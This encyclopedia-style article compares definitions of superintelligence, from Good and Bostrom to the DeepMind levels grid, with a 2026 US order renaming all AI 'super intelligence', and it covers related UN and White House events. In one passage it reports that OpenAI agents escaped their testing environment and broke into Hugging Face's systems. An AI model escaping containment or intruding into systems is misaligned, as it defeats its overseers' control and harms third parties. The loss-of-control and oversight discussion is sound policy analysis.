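# Definitions of superintelligence in political and diplomatic discourse

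## What superintelligence meant before governments adopted the word

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual domains. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 the United States government adopted "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, including the programs that people already use. The older term applies only to an extraordinarily capable machine, and perhaps no such machine exists. The government's label is written as two words (SI for short) and the older term as one, but they sound the same in speech.

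### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The older idea began as a worry about control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, turned this expectation into an argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

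Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every such activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also thought that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human intellect, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money.

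Good's argument depends on only one of the many skills in his definition, which is designing computers. A machine that far surpassed everyone at that would set off the explosion even if it could not follow a joke. The premises don't fully support the conclusion, because they show that the machine could improve on human designs but not that each improvement would come as easily as the one before. If the problems get harder faster than the machines get cleverer, the sequence levels off. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, nonetheless took Good's paragraph as the basic argument for the event that later writers named the singularity. The paragraph also explains why people argue over the definition, since the word has always implied a prediction.

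Good opened his paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depended on building such a machine early, but he later changed his mind. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat prints a 1998 biographical note in which Good, writing in the third person, suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Good reasoned that international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

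### Bostrom's definition and its four variables

The usual modern definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among the fields. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, part of an online study guide to the book. Both definitions combine four choices, and a drafter could change any one of them without changing the others.

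Definitions differ in whom they compare the machine with. Good compared it with the cleverest person alive, as did Bostrom in 1998. In 2014 Bostrom wrote only "humans", which, read literally, might mean typical ones. The two readings are far apart, because a program can know more medicine than nearly everybody and still know less than any competent doctor.

The required margin is vaguer. "Much smarter" and "greatly exceeds" rule out a machine that is only slightly better than the best people, but neither phrase comes with a number. Chalmers instead described a superintelligence as at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The comparison is helpful, but nobody has a scale for measuring the two distances.

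"Practically every field" and "virtually all domains" both allow exceptions but leave open how many and which ones. The phrase "of interest" also requires someone to decide whose interest counts. The 1998 list includes social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at mathematics but had no grasp of other people would not qualify.

Bostrom expressly left open whether a superintelligence is conscious and how it is built. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In a *FAQ* posted in August 1998, he added a human brain with extra circuitry, so the original concept does not require the intelligence to be artificial. Neither definition includes autonomy, the capacity to act without a person directing each step. A machine that only answered questions could therefore qualify, although much of the fear around the word concerns machines that pursue plans of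 their own.

Bostrom's book also distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence might take, which *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the study guide, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. Someone who thought and worked at ten times the normal pace, for example, would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, as people do in a company or an academic field. It suits work that can be divided into parts, but ten people all looking for the same fact will find it only a little sooner than one. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot. A dog, for example, could not learn algebra even with extra time. Bostrom thought that each form could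 eventually produce the others, so they differ in their initial strengths but could ultimately achieve the same things.

The collective form fits poorly with Bostrom's 1998 paper, in which he denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences because they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with "the scientific community". The book accepts groups in principle, if their performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Today's companies still don't qualify, because they are among the current systems that a candidate has to beat. Under the book's definition, a thousand copies of an AI program might together be a superintelligence when no single copy is, and an inspector who tested programs one at a time would miss it.

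### AGI, narrow skill and the levels grid

Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that roughly matches people across most intellectual tasks, between present-day programs and superintelligence. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), by researchers at Google DeepMind, separates the terms most clearly. It sorts systems by performance (how well a system does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well). It also has a Level 0, below the five in the table, for things that are not AI, such as calculators. Its placements of general systems date from September 2023, so they do not show whether newer models belong higher.

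| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system | General systems, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | None |
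| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, a chess computer | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | Stockfish, a chess program; AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None; this cell is artificial superintelligence |

The grid needs two dimensions because a system can have superhuman skill without being superintelligent. Stockfish, for example, plays chess better than any person but can do nothing else. A general system's level depends on its minimum performance across most cognitive tasks, so it may be far better at some of them. Morris and colleagues thought the chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code, but put them at Level 1 because they were weaker at most other tasks. To count as general, a system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, but it does not need physical skills.

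The grid gives firmer answers than Bostrom did on his four variables, and it differs from him on one, the margin. For Levels 2 to 4 the comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program's English prose is compared only with that of fluent writers. Whether those adults may use software is left open, and the answer could move the bar a long way. Consciousness is irrelevant because the grid measures what a system can do, not how it does it. Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible but doesn't require it. A system reaches Level 5 when it outperforms all humans by any margin, so a machine that narrowly beat the best person at a wide range of tasks would be a superintelligence for Morris and colleagues but not yet for Bostrom.

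The grid also shows how much people differ in what they mean by "AGI". Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the best language models already were AGI, which Morris and colleagues place at Level 1. Shane Legg helped popularize the use of the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, which corresponds to Level 2. In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value, which is closer to Level 4 with autonomy as an added requirement. One definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires performing all human cognitive skills "better than the smartest humans", which is equivalent to Level 5. A politician who promises AGI, or promises to prevent it, may mean any level in the right-hand column.

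The grid's weak point is breadth, which it classes only as narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead divides generality into five degrees. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that Morris and colleagues had treated a matter of degree as a yes-or-no property. The objection is reasonable, because a system that masters law, medicine and programming but nothing else does not clearly belong in either column.

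### Labels, thresholds and what a definition covers

Some definitions of AI terms are labels for whatever systems exist, while others set a threshold of capability that a system can fail to reach. "Aircraft" is a label, and "supersonic aircraft" has a threshold, the speed of sound. If a government decided to call all aircraft "supersonics", the word would include crop dusters, and no flight test could show that an aircraft wasn't one.

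Sentences about superintelligence change meaning depending on whether the word has a threshold or is a label for AI in general. If it has a threshold, "Superintelligence does not exist yet" is a factual claim that someone could refute by producing a machine that meets it. If the word covers all AI, the sentence is false, and so is any forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A ban on superintelligence would then apply to existing software such as spelling checkers.

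Defining a threshold requires a way to test whether a system has crossed it. Under Morris and colleagues' approach, a tester can show fairly easily that a system has failed by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot adequately perform. Showing that a system has succeeded is harder. They would expect it to pass a very high percentage of a large and growing set of tests, though probably not all of them, but they declined to name the percentage and did not write the tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the grid, still found that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Results also depend on the tester's skill. Morris and colleagues judged the image generator DALL-E 2 to be Expert in principle but perhaps only Competent when most people used it, because few users knew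 how to write good instructions for it.

Anyone who wanted to put the grid into a law would also have to pick a row. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, notes that the grid has no single threshold and no fixed procedure for revising it, and that the choice of benchmarks remains linked to the company whose researchers devised the grid. Some researchers prefer numerical thresholds from the start. In *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), a system reaches the "self-improving" level only if, among other conditions, its measured rate of improvement stays above zero for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. An inspector could check that condition, but its precision doesn't show that seven days is a better threshold than five or fifty.

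A legal definition is over-inclusive when it covers things that lawmakers had no reason to regulate, and under-inclusive when it omits things that they did have reason to regulate. A minimum driving age is both, because it bars some careful teenagers and allows reckless forty-year-olds to drive. Suppose that legislators want to restrict machines that people could not control, and define them as "any system that outperforms every human at an intellectual task". This would also cover Stockfish and AlphaFold, which they had no reason to restrict. If they change the ending to "at all intellectual tasks", a developer could avoid the law with a system that designs poisons better than any chemist but writes poetry worse than some people do. Morris and colleagues similarly warn that a system might acquire strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could be dangerous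 and still rank low in the general column of their classification, because its level depends on its performance at most tasks, not at its best ones.

Timing can cause the same omission. A definition based on the share of jobs that a machine has replaced would cover nothing still inside a laboratory, however capable it was. This gives lawmakers a further reason to agree with Morris and colleagues, who want to judge systems by their potential rather than their deployment. Drafters sometimes use a proxy threshold, a measurable stand-in for capability such as the amount of computation used in training. This is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetical steps of a computer. Officials can check a proxy more easily than intelligence, but it will also cover some large, weak systems and miss some small, capable ones.

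A label that covers all AI rarely leaves anything out, and its excess breadth does little harm when officials use it only to name an office or an agenda item. But once a licence or a ban depends on the label, the rule applies to every grammar checker. The acceptable amount of error therefore depends on the rule. A ban that mistakenly covers a chess program takes a harmless product off the market. An equally broad duty to telephone another government about accidents only leads to some unnecessary calls, although the officials who receive them may eventually stop taking them seriously.

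## The United States order renaming AI as super intelligence

Within ten days in September 2026, President Donald Trump polled his Truth Social followers on a new name for AI, announced the result at the United Nations, and signed an executive order making "super intelligence" the official name. Because a president can tell federal agencies which words to use but cannot rewrite a statute, the order attached the new name to the existing legal definition of AI, which sets no minimum level of capability.

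### The polls and the General Assembly speech

Trump suggested "supreme intelligence" in late 2025 but left the decision to the industry's leaders, according to Gândul's *Trump vrea să schimbe termenul de „inteligență artificială”. Ce variante oferă*. He returned to the idea on 19 September 2026, the same week he dismissed concerns about AI as a "hoax". In a post quoted in Anews' *Trump opens poll proposing renaming artificial intelligence* (2026), he wrote that many people found the words "Artificial Intelligence" "inaccurate, and very ineloquent". He offered Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence as replacements.

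Press reports differ on the options, partly because Trump kept changing them. The opening of Yeni Şafak's *Trump opens poll proposing new name for artificial intelligence* lists only Superior and Extreme, although a later paragraph also includes Supreme. The shorter list matches a second poll that Trump posted on Sunday after removing Supreme. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Superior’ or ‘Extreme Intelligence’?*, he said Supreme was "losing badly" because of its "relationship to the Supreme Court". Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reports instead that he removed it because it had angered some of his religious followers.

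"Super intelligence" was not an option in either earlier poll. It appeared on Monday, 21 September, when Trump asked his followers to choose between Super and Superior. The New Republic's *Trump Tells U.N. He’s Renaming AI Based on a Social Media Poll* puts the winning margin at 30 percent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Super took 65% of more than 50,000 votes, which gives the same margin. The poll almost certainly came before Trump's speech to the General Assembly, because The New Republic's article on the speech includes the result, although Stanciuc places the poll afterward. None of the reported polls offered the option of keeping the old name. The voters were Trump's followers on his own platform, so the result is weak evidence of what the wider public would have preferred.

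Trump announced the new name to the General Assembly on Tuesday, 22 September. He said that US government documents "and hopefully the world's" would use it. He objected mainly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake, and it is not fake", and he called the new name "much more accurate". In the same speech he rejected any international scheme to control the technology.

Trump treated the two names as interchangeable from the beginning. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him starting a sentence with "Whoever wins AI" and then correcting himself with "And now I say, whoever wins SI". He was talking about a race with China, which he said the United States already led "by a lot". Nothing in the reported passages suggests that a system would have to reach a certain level of ability to be called super intelligence.

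### The order's purpose, policy and exemptions

Trump signed Executive Order 14434 a week later, on 29 September, the same day that he and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the order. The Hindustan Times printed the order's full text, which has four sections.

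Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, credits American scientists with naming the field and claims that today's technologies "far exceed what was envisioned" when the name came into use. It says that frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and concludes that these systems, as they improve, come to represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence".

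The first of these claims is correct. IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'* traces the name to a research proposal of 31 August 1955, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon planned a summer project at Dartmouth College. The second claim is doubtful. Today's systems may well exceed what most people expected in 1955, but not what the field's founders could imagine, since Turing had already predicted in 1951 that machines would overtake people.

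Under the policy at the end of Section 1, the executive branch must now say Super Intelligence or SI instead of Artificial Intelligence or AI, and it "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The second requirement is unclear. Read literally, it might let an official ignore a letter because the writer had asked about AI. But Section 2, which contains the instructions to agencies, only requires them to use the new terms themselves. It does not cover other people's use of the old terms or define which settings are "applicable".

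The instructions cover official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and "other non-statutory documents". Agencies do not have to alter existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents. The exemption covers only existing documents, so new contracts seem to need the new term wherever the law allows it. For some years, then, an official could be managing two contracts for the same software, one using the term AI and the other SI.

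Under Section 4, the order does not reduce any agency's legal authority, and nobody can enforce it in court. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, adds that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and sets no penalty for ignoring it.

### A definition with no threshold

Section 3 defines SI, for the purposes of the order, as "the technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), a paragraph of the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, gives the statute's definition of AI, which covers any "machine-based system" that can work towards "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment.

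Unlike Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the statute does not require a system to outperform the best people, or anyone at all. It also does not require breadth, so a system that makes only one kind of prediction can qualify. A spam filter does, because it predicts whether a message is junk and decides which folder to put it in. The statute is narrower than Bostrom's concept in one respect, because it covers only machine-based systems, which would probably exclude the cultured brain tissue that his 1998 paper allowed.

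The statute only requires that a system *can* work towards "human-defined objectives", and a very capable machine surely could. But Good worried about a machine that people could no longer control, and such a machine might set its own objectives. A lawyer could argue, though weakly, that it would then fall outside the definition. A drafter who wanted a new definition to cover dangerous systems would therefore have good reason to remove "human-defined objectives".

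The definition doesn't match the purpose clause. Section 1 justifies the new name by pointing to "today's frontier systems", which are the most capable general-purpose models, but Section 3 applies it to everything the statute covers. Section 1 also describes the technology as "not merely" AI, which implies that SI is something more than AI, while Section 3 treats the two as the same thing.

When a statement of purpose conflicts with a definition, lawyers normally follow the definition. SI is therefore a label that sets no capability threshold. Drafting the order this way is sensible because thousands of officials have to apply it to letters and web pages, and they can replace one term with another without testing any software. If the name had applied only to frontier systems, every agency would have had to work out which of its programs were capable enough to qualify. The broad definition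 suits a rule about vocabulary, but it does not support the claim that the new term is more accurate.

### The definition that Kratsios had to propose

The borrowed definition applies until a later presidential action or an Act of Congress replaces it. Trump could therefore change what SI means in executive branch documents by signing another order, but only Congress can change the definition of AI in the statute.

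Section 3 also gave Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send Trump proposed legislative language for a permanent definition. The definition had to reflect "the capabilities described in section 1", and Kratsios had to assess whether it should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing definition of AI. He also had to draft any matching amendments to other laws and recommend any further executive action.

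No text of the proposal had become public by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline. The order required him to send the proposal to the president, not to publish it, so the lack of a public text is poor evidence that he was late. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not say whether the proposal will ever be made public.

His instructions conflicted. If he followed Section 1 closely, his definition would have to cover only systems able to do "much more than imitate or automate" parts of human intelligence. He would then need a test for "much more", a kind of question Morris and colleagues left open when they declined to name a passing score for their levels. Agencies would also need a new name for all the software below the threshold, because the order requires them to stop calling it AI. If he kept the present scope, agencies could continue as they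 are, but the definition would not reflect the capabilities in Section 1.

Wiley expects that the administration may expand the definition to include frontier technologies, though the present definition already seems to include them. For example, a chatbot that advises someone on which laptop to buy is a machine-based system making a recommendation. An expansion could close one gap, because the statute does not list text or images among a system's outputs, and someone could dispute whether a program that only draws pictures makes a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. But a drafter could fix that by adding a few words about generated content, without claiming that the system is superintelligent.

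Arnold & Porter notes that a broader or narrower definition could change which products existing laws cover. For example, a law might require agencies to test every AI system they buy. If Congress replaced "AI" with "SI" in that law and defined SI as frontier models only, agencies would no longer have to test a simple program that screens benefit claims, even though it might reject thousands of valid ones.

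### How agencies have used the label

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, was among the first agencies to respond. Wiley's alert of 2 October quotes a notice on NIST's website that it "is working to update its communications" to include the new term. Two days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. In September, before the renaming, Trump had said he planned to create an "AI Force".

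Other agencies used the term in November. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, held a roundtable on 9 November about "machine-understandable data in the age of super intelligence", as Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026) reports. A Commerce Department notice of 27 November used the term for an export programme.

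The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) switched from "AI" to "SI" on 16 November. The FDA (2026) warns in a notice that both terms may appear on its website during the transition. On its main page about the subject, the FDA (2026) describes SI as "formerly known as Artificial Intelligence or AI". This is probably the plainest official account of what the label means, and it includes no claim about capability. According to IBTimes UK, the FDA also said the order placed no new obligations on people who submit information to the agency. Drug companies can apparently keep writing "AI" in their applications, even though the order set a policy of not acknowledging the term.

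The FDA has to call the AI software in its food programme SI, however capable it is. The National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026) lists planned uses that include screening imports, analysing nutrition labels, and detecting contaminants and allergens. The results will inform the work of the agency's scientists without replacing their judgement. Some of this software may be very advanced, but analysing a nutrition label does not require a machine that surpasses the best human minds.

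Even the White House has adopted the new name unevenly. The menu above its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order still listed a page called "Lead the World in AI" and linked to AI.gov.

### Two vocabularies for the same software

Outside the federal government, state legislatures, companies and international standards bodies are free to keep the old term, which most of their existing documents use. Wiley warns that federal language could diverge from state laws, international industry standards and companies' own compliance programmes. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, similarly describes "two vocabularies" that may refer to the same systems in some settings but not in every legal or practical one.

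A company that sells scheduling software to a federal hospital might have a new contract that requires it to list any SI in its products, while a state law requires it to list any AI. For now, the two lists can probably be much the same, apart from differences that already existed between the federal and state definitions of AI. Wiley still advises contractors to ask agencies, where necessary, to confirm that their requirements have not changed. If Congress later defines SI more narrowly, the two lists will no longer match, and a company that treated the terms as synonyms could unknowingly break one of the rules.

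Federal law can also override state law (preemption). The order does not mention preemption, but the full text of Wiley's alert, on the legal website Mondaq, suggests that the legislation Kratsios was preparing could include it. A law that prevented states from regulating "super intelligence" would block state rules on almost any automated decision under the present definition, but it might affect only a few companies' models if the definition set a high threshold.

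Trump has suggested that people outside the government will have to use the new name too. On 8 October he posted that the White House considered anyone who used the old term to be "THE ENEMY". On 28 November, the day of the Kratsios deadline, he complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* quotes his claim that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, "will soon be making that term mandatory". Trump did not say for whom, and the SEC had not announced a formal change by the following day.

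The SEC could press public companies to adopt the term by issuing guidance or having its staff question companies that used the old term in their filings, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). A binding rule would probably need a formal process, including a cost-benefit analysis, and could face a First Amendment challenge on free-speech grounds. *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?*, published by the free-speech organisation FIRE, says the government can generally tell its own staff which words to use at work, but argues that forcing companies to repeat the president's opinion of a technology would raise serious constitutional problems.

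Bloomberg also reports that one of the SEC's statutes lets the agency define terms and treat a similar term as misleading when it might confuse investors. Using that power here would be strange, because an investor who knew the older meaning of superintelligence would be more confused by a company claiming to run its warehouses with super intelligence than by one claiming to use AI.

### The arguments over the name

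The administration objects first, and reasonably, to the word "artificial". The word can mean man-made but real, as in artificial light, or fake, as in artificial flowers, and someone new to the subject might take "artificial intelligence" in the second sense. According to Stanciuc's summary of the White House fact sheet, the administration also objects that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. These are reasons to drop "artificial" but not to add "super", since "machine intelligence" would have answered both objections without claiming anything about how capable the machines are.

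The other argument for the renaming is that the technology has changed so much that it needs a new name. That would be a reasonable argument for giving frontier models their own name, but not for giving the same name to a program that checks food labels.

Critics object that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes the change as an attempt to rebrand AI "with an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objects that the term already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks. Spelling could distinguish the two meanings, since the administration uses two words and the older term is one, but press coverage does not always keep them separate. MeriTalk prints "superintelligence" as one word in several places in Trump's speech, and the summary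 above Dickey's article on the order also uses one word. Officials who want to warn about the hypothetical machines now have to explain that they do not mean existing AI software.

Many critics also think the real aim is to make an unpopular technology sound better. The Hindustan Times describes the change as an effort to shift increasingly negative public opinion, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Trump gave the critics some support when he told the General Assembly that the new name "sounds much better". The New Republic doubts that the renaming will win anyone over and expects it to bring ridicule.

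A name chosen for publicity could still be accurate. The definition in Section 3 is better evidence of accuracy than the motive is, because it shows that the government has not made the name depend on any capability. The name may also fail as publicity, since people who look up "superintelligence" will find decades of writing about machines that escape human control, which is the fear that Trump has been telling the public to ignore.

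## The Security Council briefing and the White House accord

On 23 September 2026, six days before Trump signed the order and before the new name had a definition, Michael Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council that the United States would not accept global control of "superintelligence". At the same meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that people might lose control of very capable machines, a danger long associated with the word "superintelligence", but they called the machines AI. The following week, six companies signed an accord whose title includes "Super Intelligence" but whose duties apply only to frontier models.

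### Four briefings about AI

France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. Shang and Tan (2026) give the meeting's title as "Artificial Intelligence and International Security" in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, in The Times of Israel, reports that the Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023, when China said that the technology should not become a "runaway horse".

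dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that AI systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports his view that no person, company or country should be able to use "the most powerful AI models" to impose a worldview on everyone else. That phrase ranks models against one another without setting a level of ability, so it would always fit some model, even a weak one. Altman also asked for international cooperation, and for democratic governments to shape decisions that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make. Governments could agree to all of this without defining the systems involved.

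Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made more specific requests. He was worried about the misuse of AI models and the loss of control over them. He suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, along with better evaluation methods and common global standards for testing models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

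These requests need different definitions. The weapons ban could safely cover all AI, from frontier models to simple statistical programs, because it depends on what someone does with the software. But a duty to test for loss of control needs a threshold, because it could not sensibly apply to programs like spam filters. Amodei did not propose a threshold in the remarks that the press quoted.

He also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to ensure that "every successive technology that we release is actually safe". The word "release" leaves out models that a company is still training or testing. Another speaker told the Council that OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that the agents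 had first escaped from their testing environment, so a law with the same wording as the promise might not have covered the attack.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing such incidents. He worried less about how powerful AI is than about how unevenly it is shared, an "asymmetry" he called the biggest risk. His company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. This is a good argument against strict limits on capable models, since the limits would also apply to defenders, but a weaker one against a duty to test those models. Delangue also complained about "anthropomorphic framing and sci-fi imagery" in discussions of AI, which a government is unlikely to reduce by renaming its software "super intelligence."

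Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" and denied that companies were trapped in a race. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for governments to license frontier AI. Of all the proposals made that day, licensing would depend most on a definition, because a developer must know whether it needs a licence before it starts work. "Frontier" is an awkward term for this purpose because it means the most capable models at a given time. A model could stop needing a licence when a rival overtook it, even though it would be just as dangerous. Regulators would instead have to fix a level of capability, or a proxy for it, and keep older models above that level under licence.

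### What Kratsios meant by superintelligence

None of those four speakers used the word "superintelligence" in the remarks that the press quoted, but Kratsios did. According to MeriTalk, he said his government would reject any "globalist scheme of control for superintelligence". If he meant the word in its older sense, he was refusing international control only of a hypothetical machine, and his government could still have accepted rules for every model in use. If he was using it as the new label for AI, he was refusing global control of all AI.

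His earlier speeches make the second reading almost certain, because they state the same policy using the term "AI". In September 2025 he told the Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He said much the same in February 2026, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

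The rest of the speech is also consistent with using "superintelligence" as a label for existing AI. Kratsios said that a prosperous future depended on "sovereign nations that adopt superintelligence" and "responsible companies that build it", and nations can adopt only technology that exists. He also described the United States as "the leader in frontier superintelligence", where "frontier" would be redundant if "superintelligence" already meant only the most capable systems.

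Journalists nonetheless explained the word differently. Anews' *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026) correctly treats it as Trump's term for artificial intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* explains the word in the same speech as "frontier artificial intelligence capabilities", which would make the American refusal much narrower. In Polish, RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* prints the new official term as "superinteligencja", a single word that Polish writers also use for Bostrom's concept, so spelling cannot distinguish the two meanings as it sometimes can in English.

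Kratsios asked other governments to legislate for their own people and wanted the Council to focus on sharing best practices. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. This is a fair warning, but it applies equally to national and international regulators, since a parliament can misunderstand a technology too. His argument that each country needs its own experts is probably stronger, because even a global rule would depend on national officials to enforce it.

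His refusal may still allow some of Amodei's requests. Neither a common standard for testing models nor an agreement to report accidents has to involve a global regulator. Whether either would count as a "scheme of control" depends on who could compel a company to comply. Negotiators can settle that question separately from the definition of superintelligence, and might make more progress by starting with it.

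### The other governments

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI. Barrot wanted an international framework to regulate the technology. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. Press accounts of their remarks use "AI" or "the technology", not Trump's new term.

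Shortly before the session, more than 20 countries had reportedly called for binding safety rules. Such rules need a more exact definition than a speech does, because companies and governments have to know when they are breaking them. The Council can adopt binding resolutions, but the United States, as a permanent member, can veto them. RMF24 reports that the session ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development.

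### An accord on super intelligence with duties for frontier models

Trump and the six company leaders signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on 29 September. The accord fills one page, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The company leaders were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia.

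The two halves of the title do not cover the same systems. Under the order Trump signed the same day, "Super Intelligence" includes every program that meets the statutory definition of AI. But Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord's duties fall on companies that train and deploy frontier models. The passages quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* do not define either term or set a level of capability at which a model counts as frontier.

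The signatories committed themselves to four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also supposed to stop models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
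3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

The first layer applies during training as well as deployment, so it covers the unreleased models that Amodei's promise to the Council left out. This is probably the accord's most useful choice of scope, because a model can do harm while its developers are still testing it, and a company that kept its best model for its own use would otherwise have no duties.

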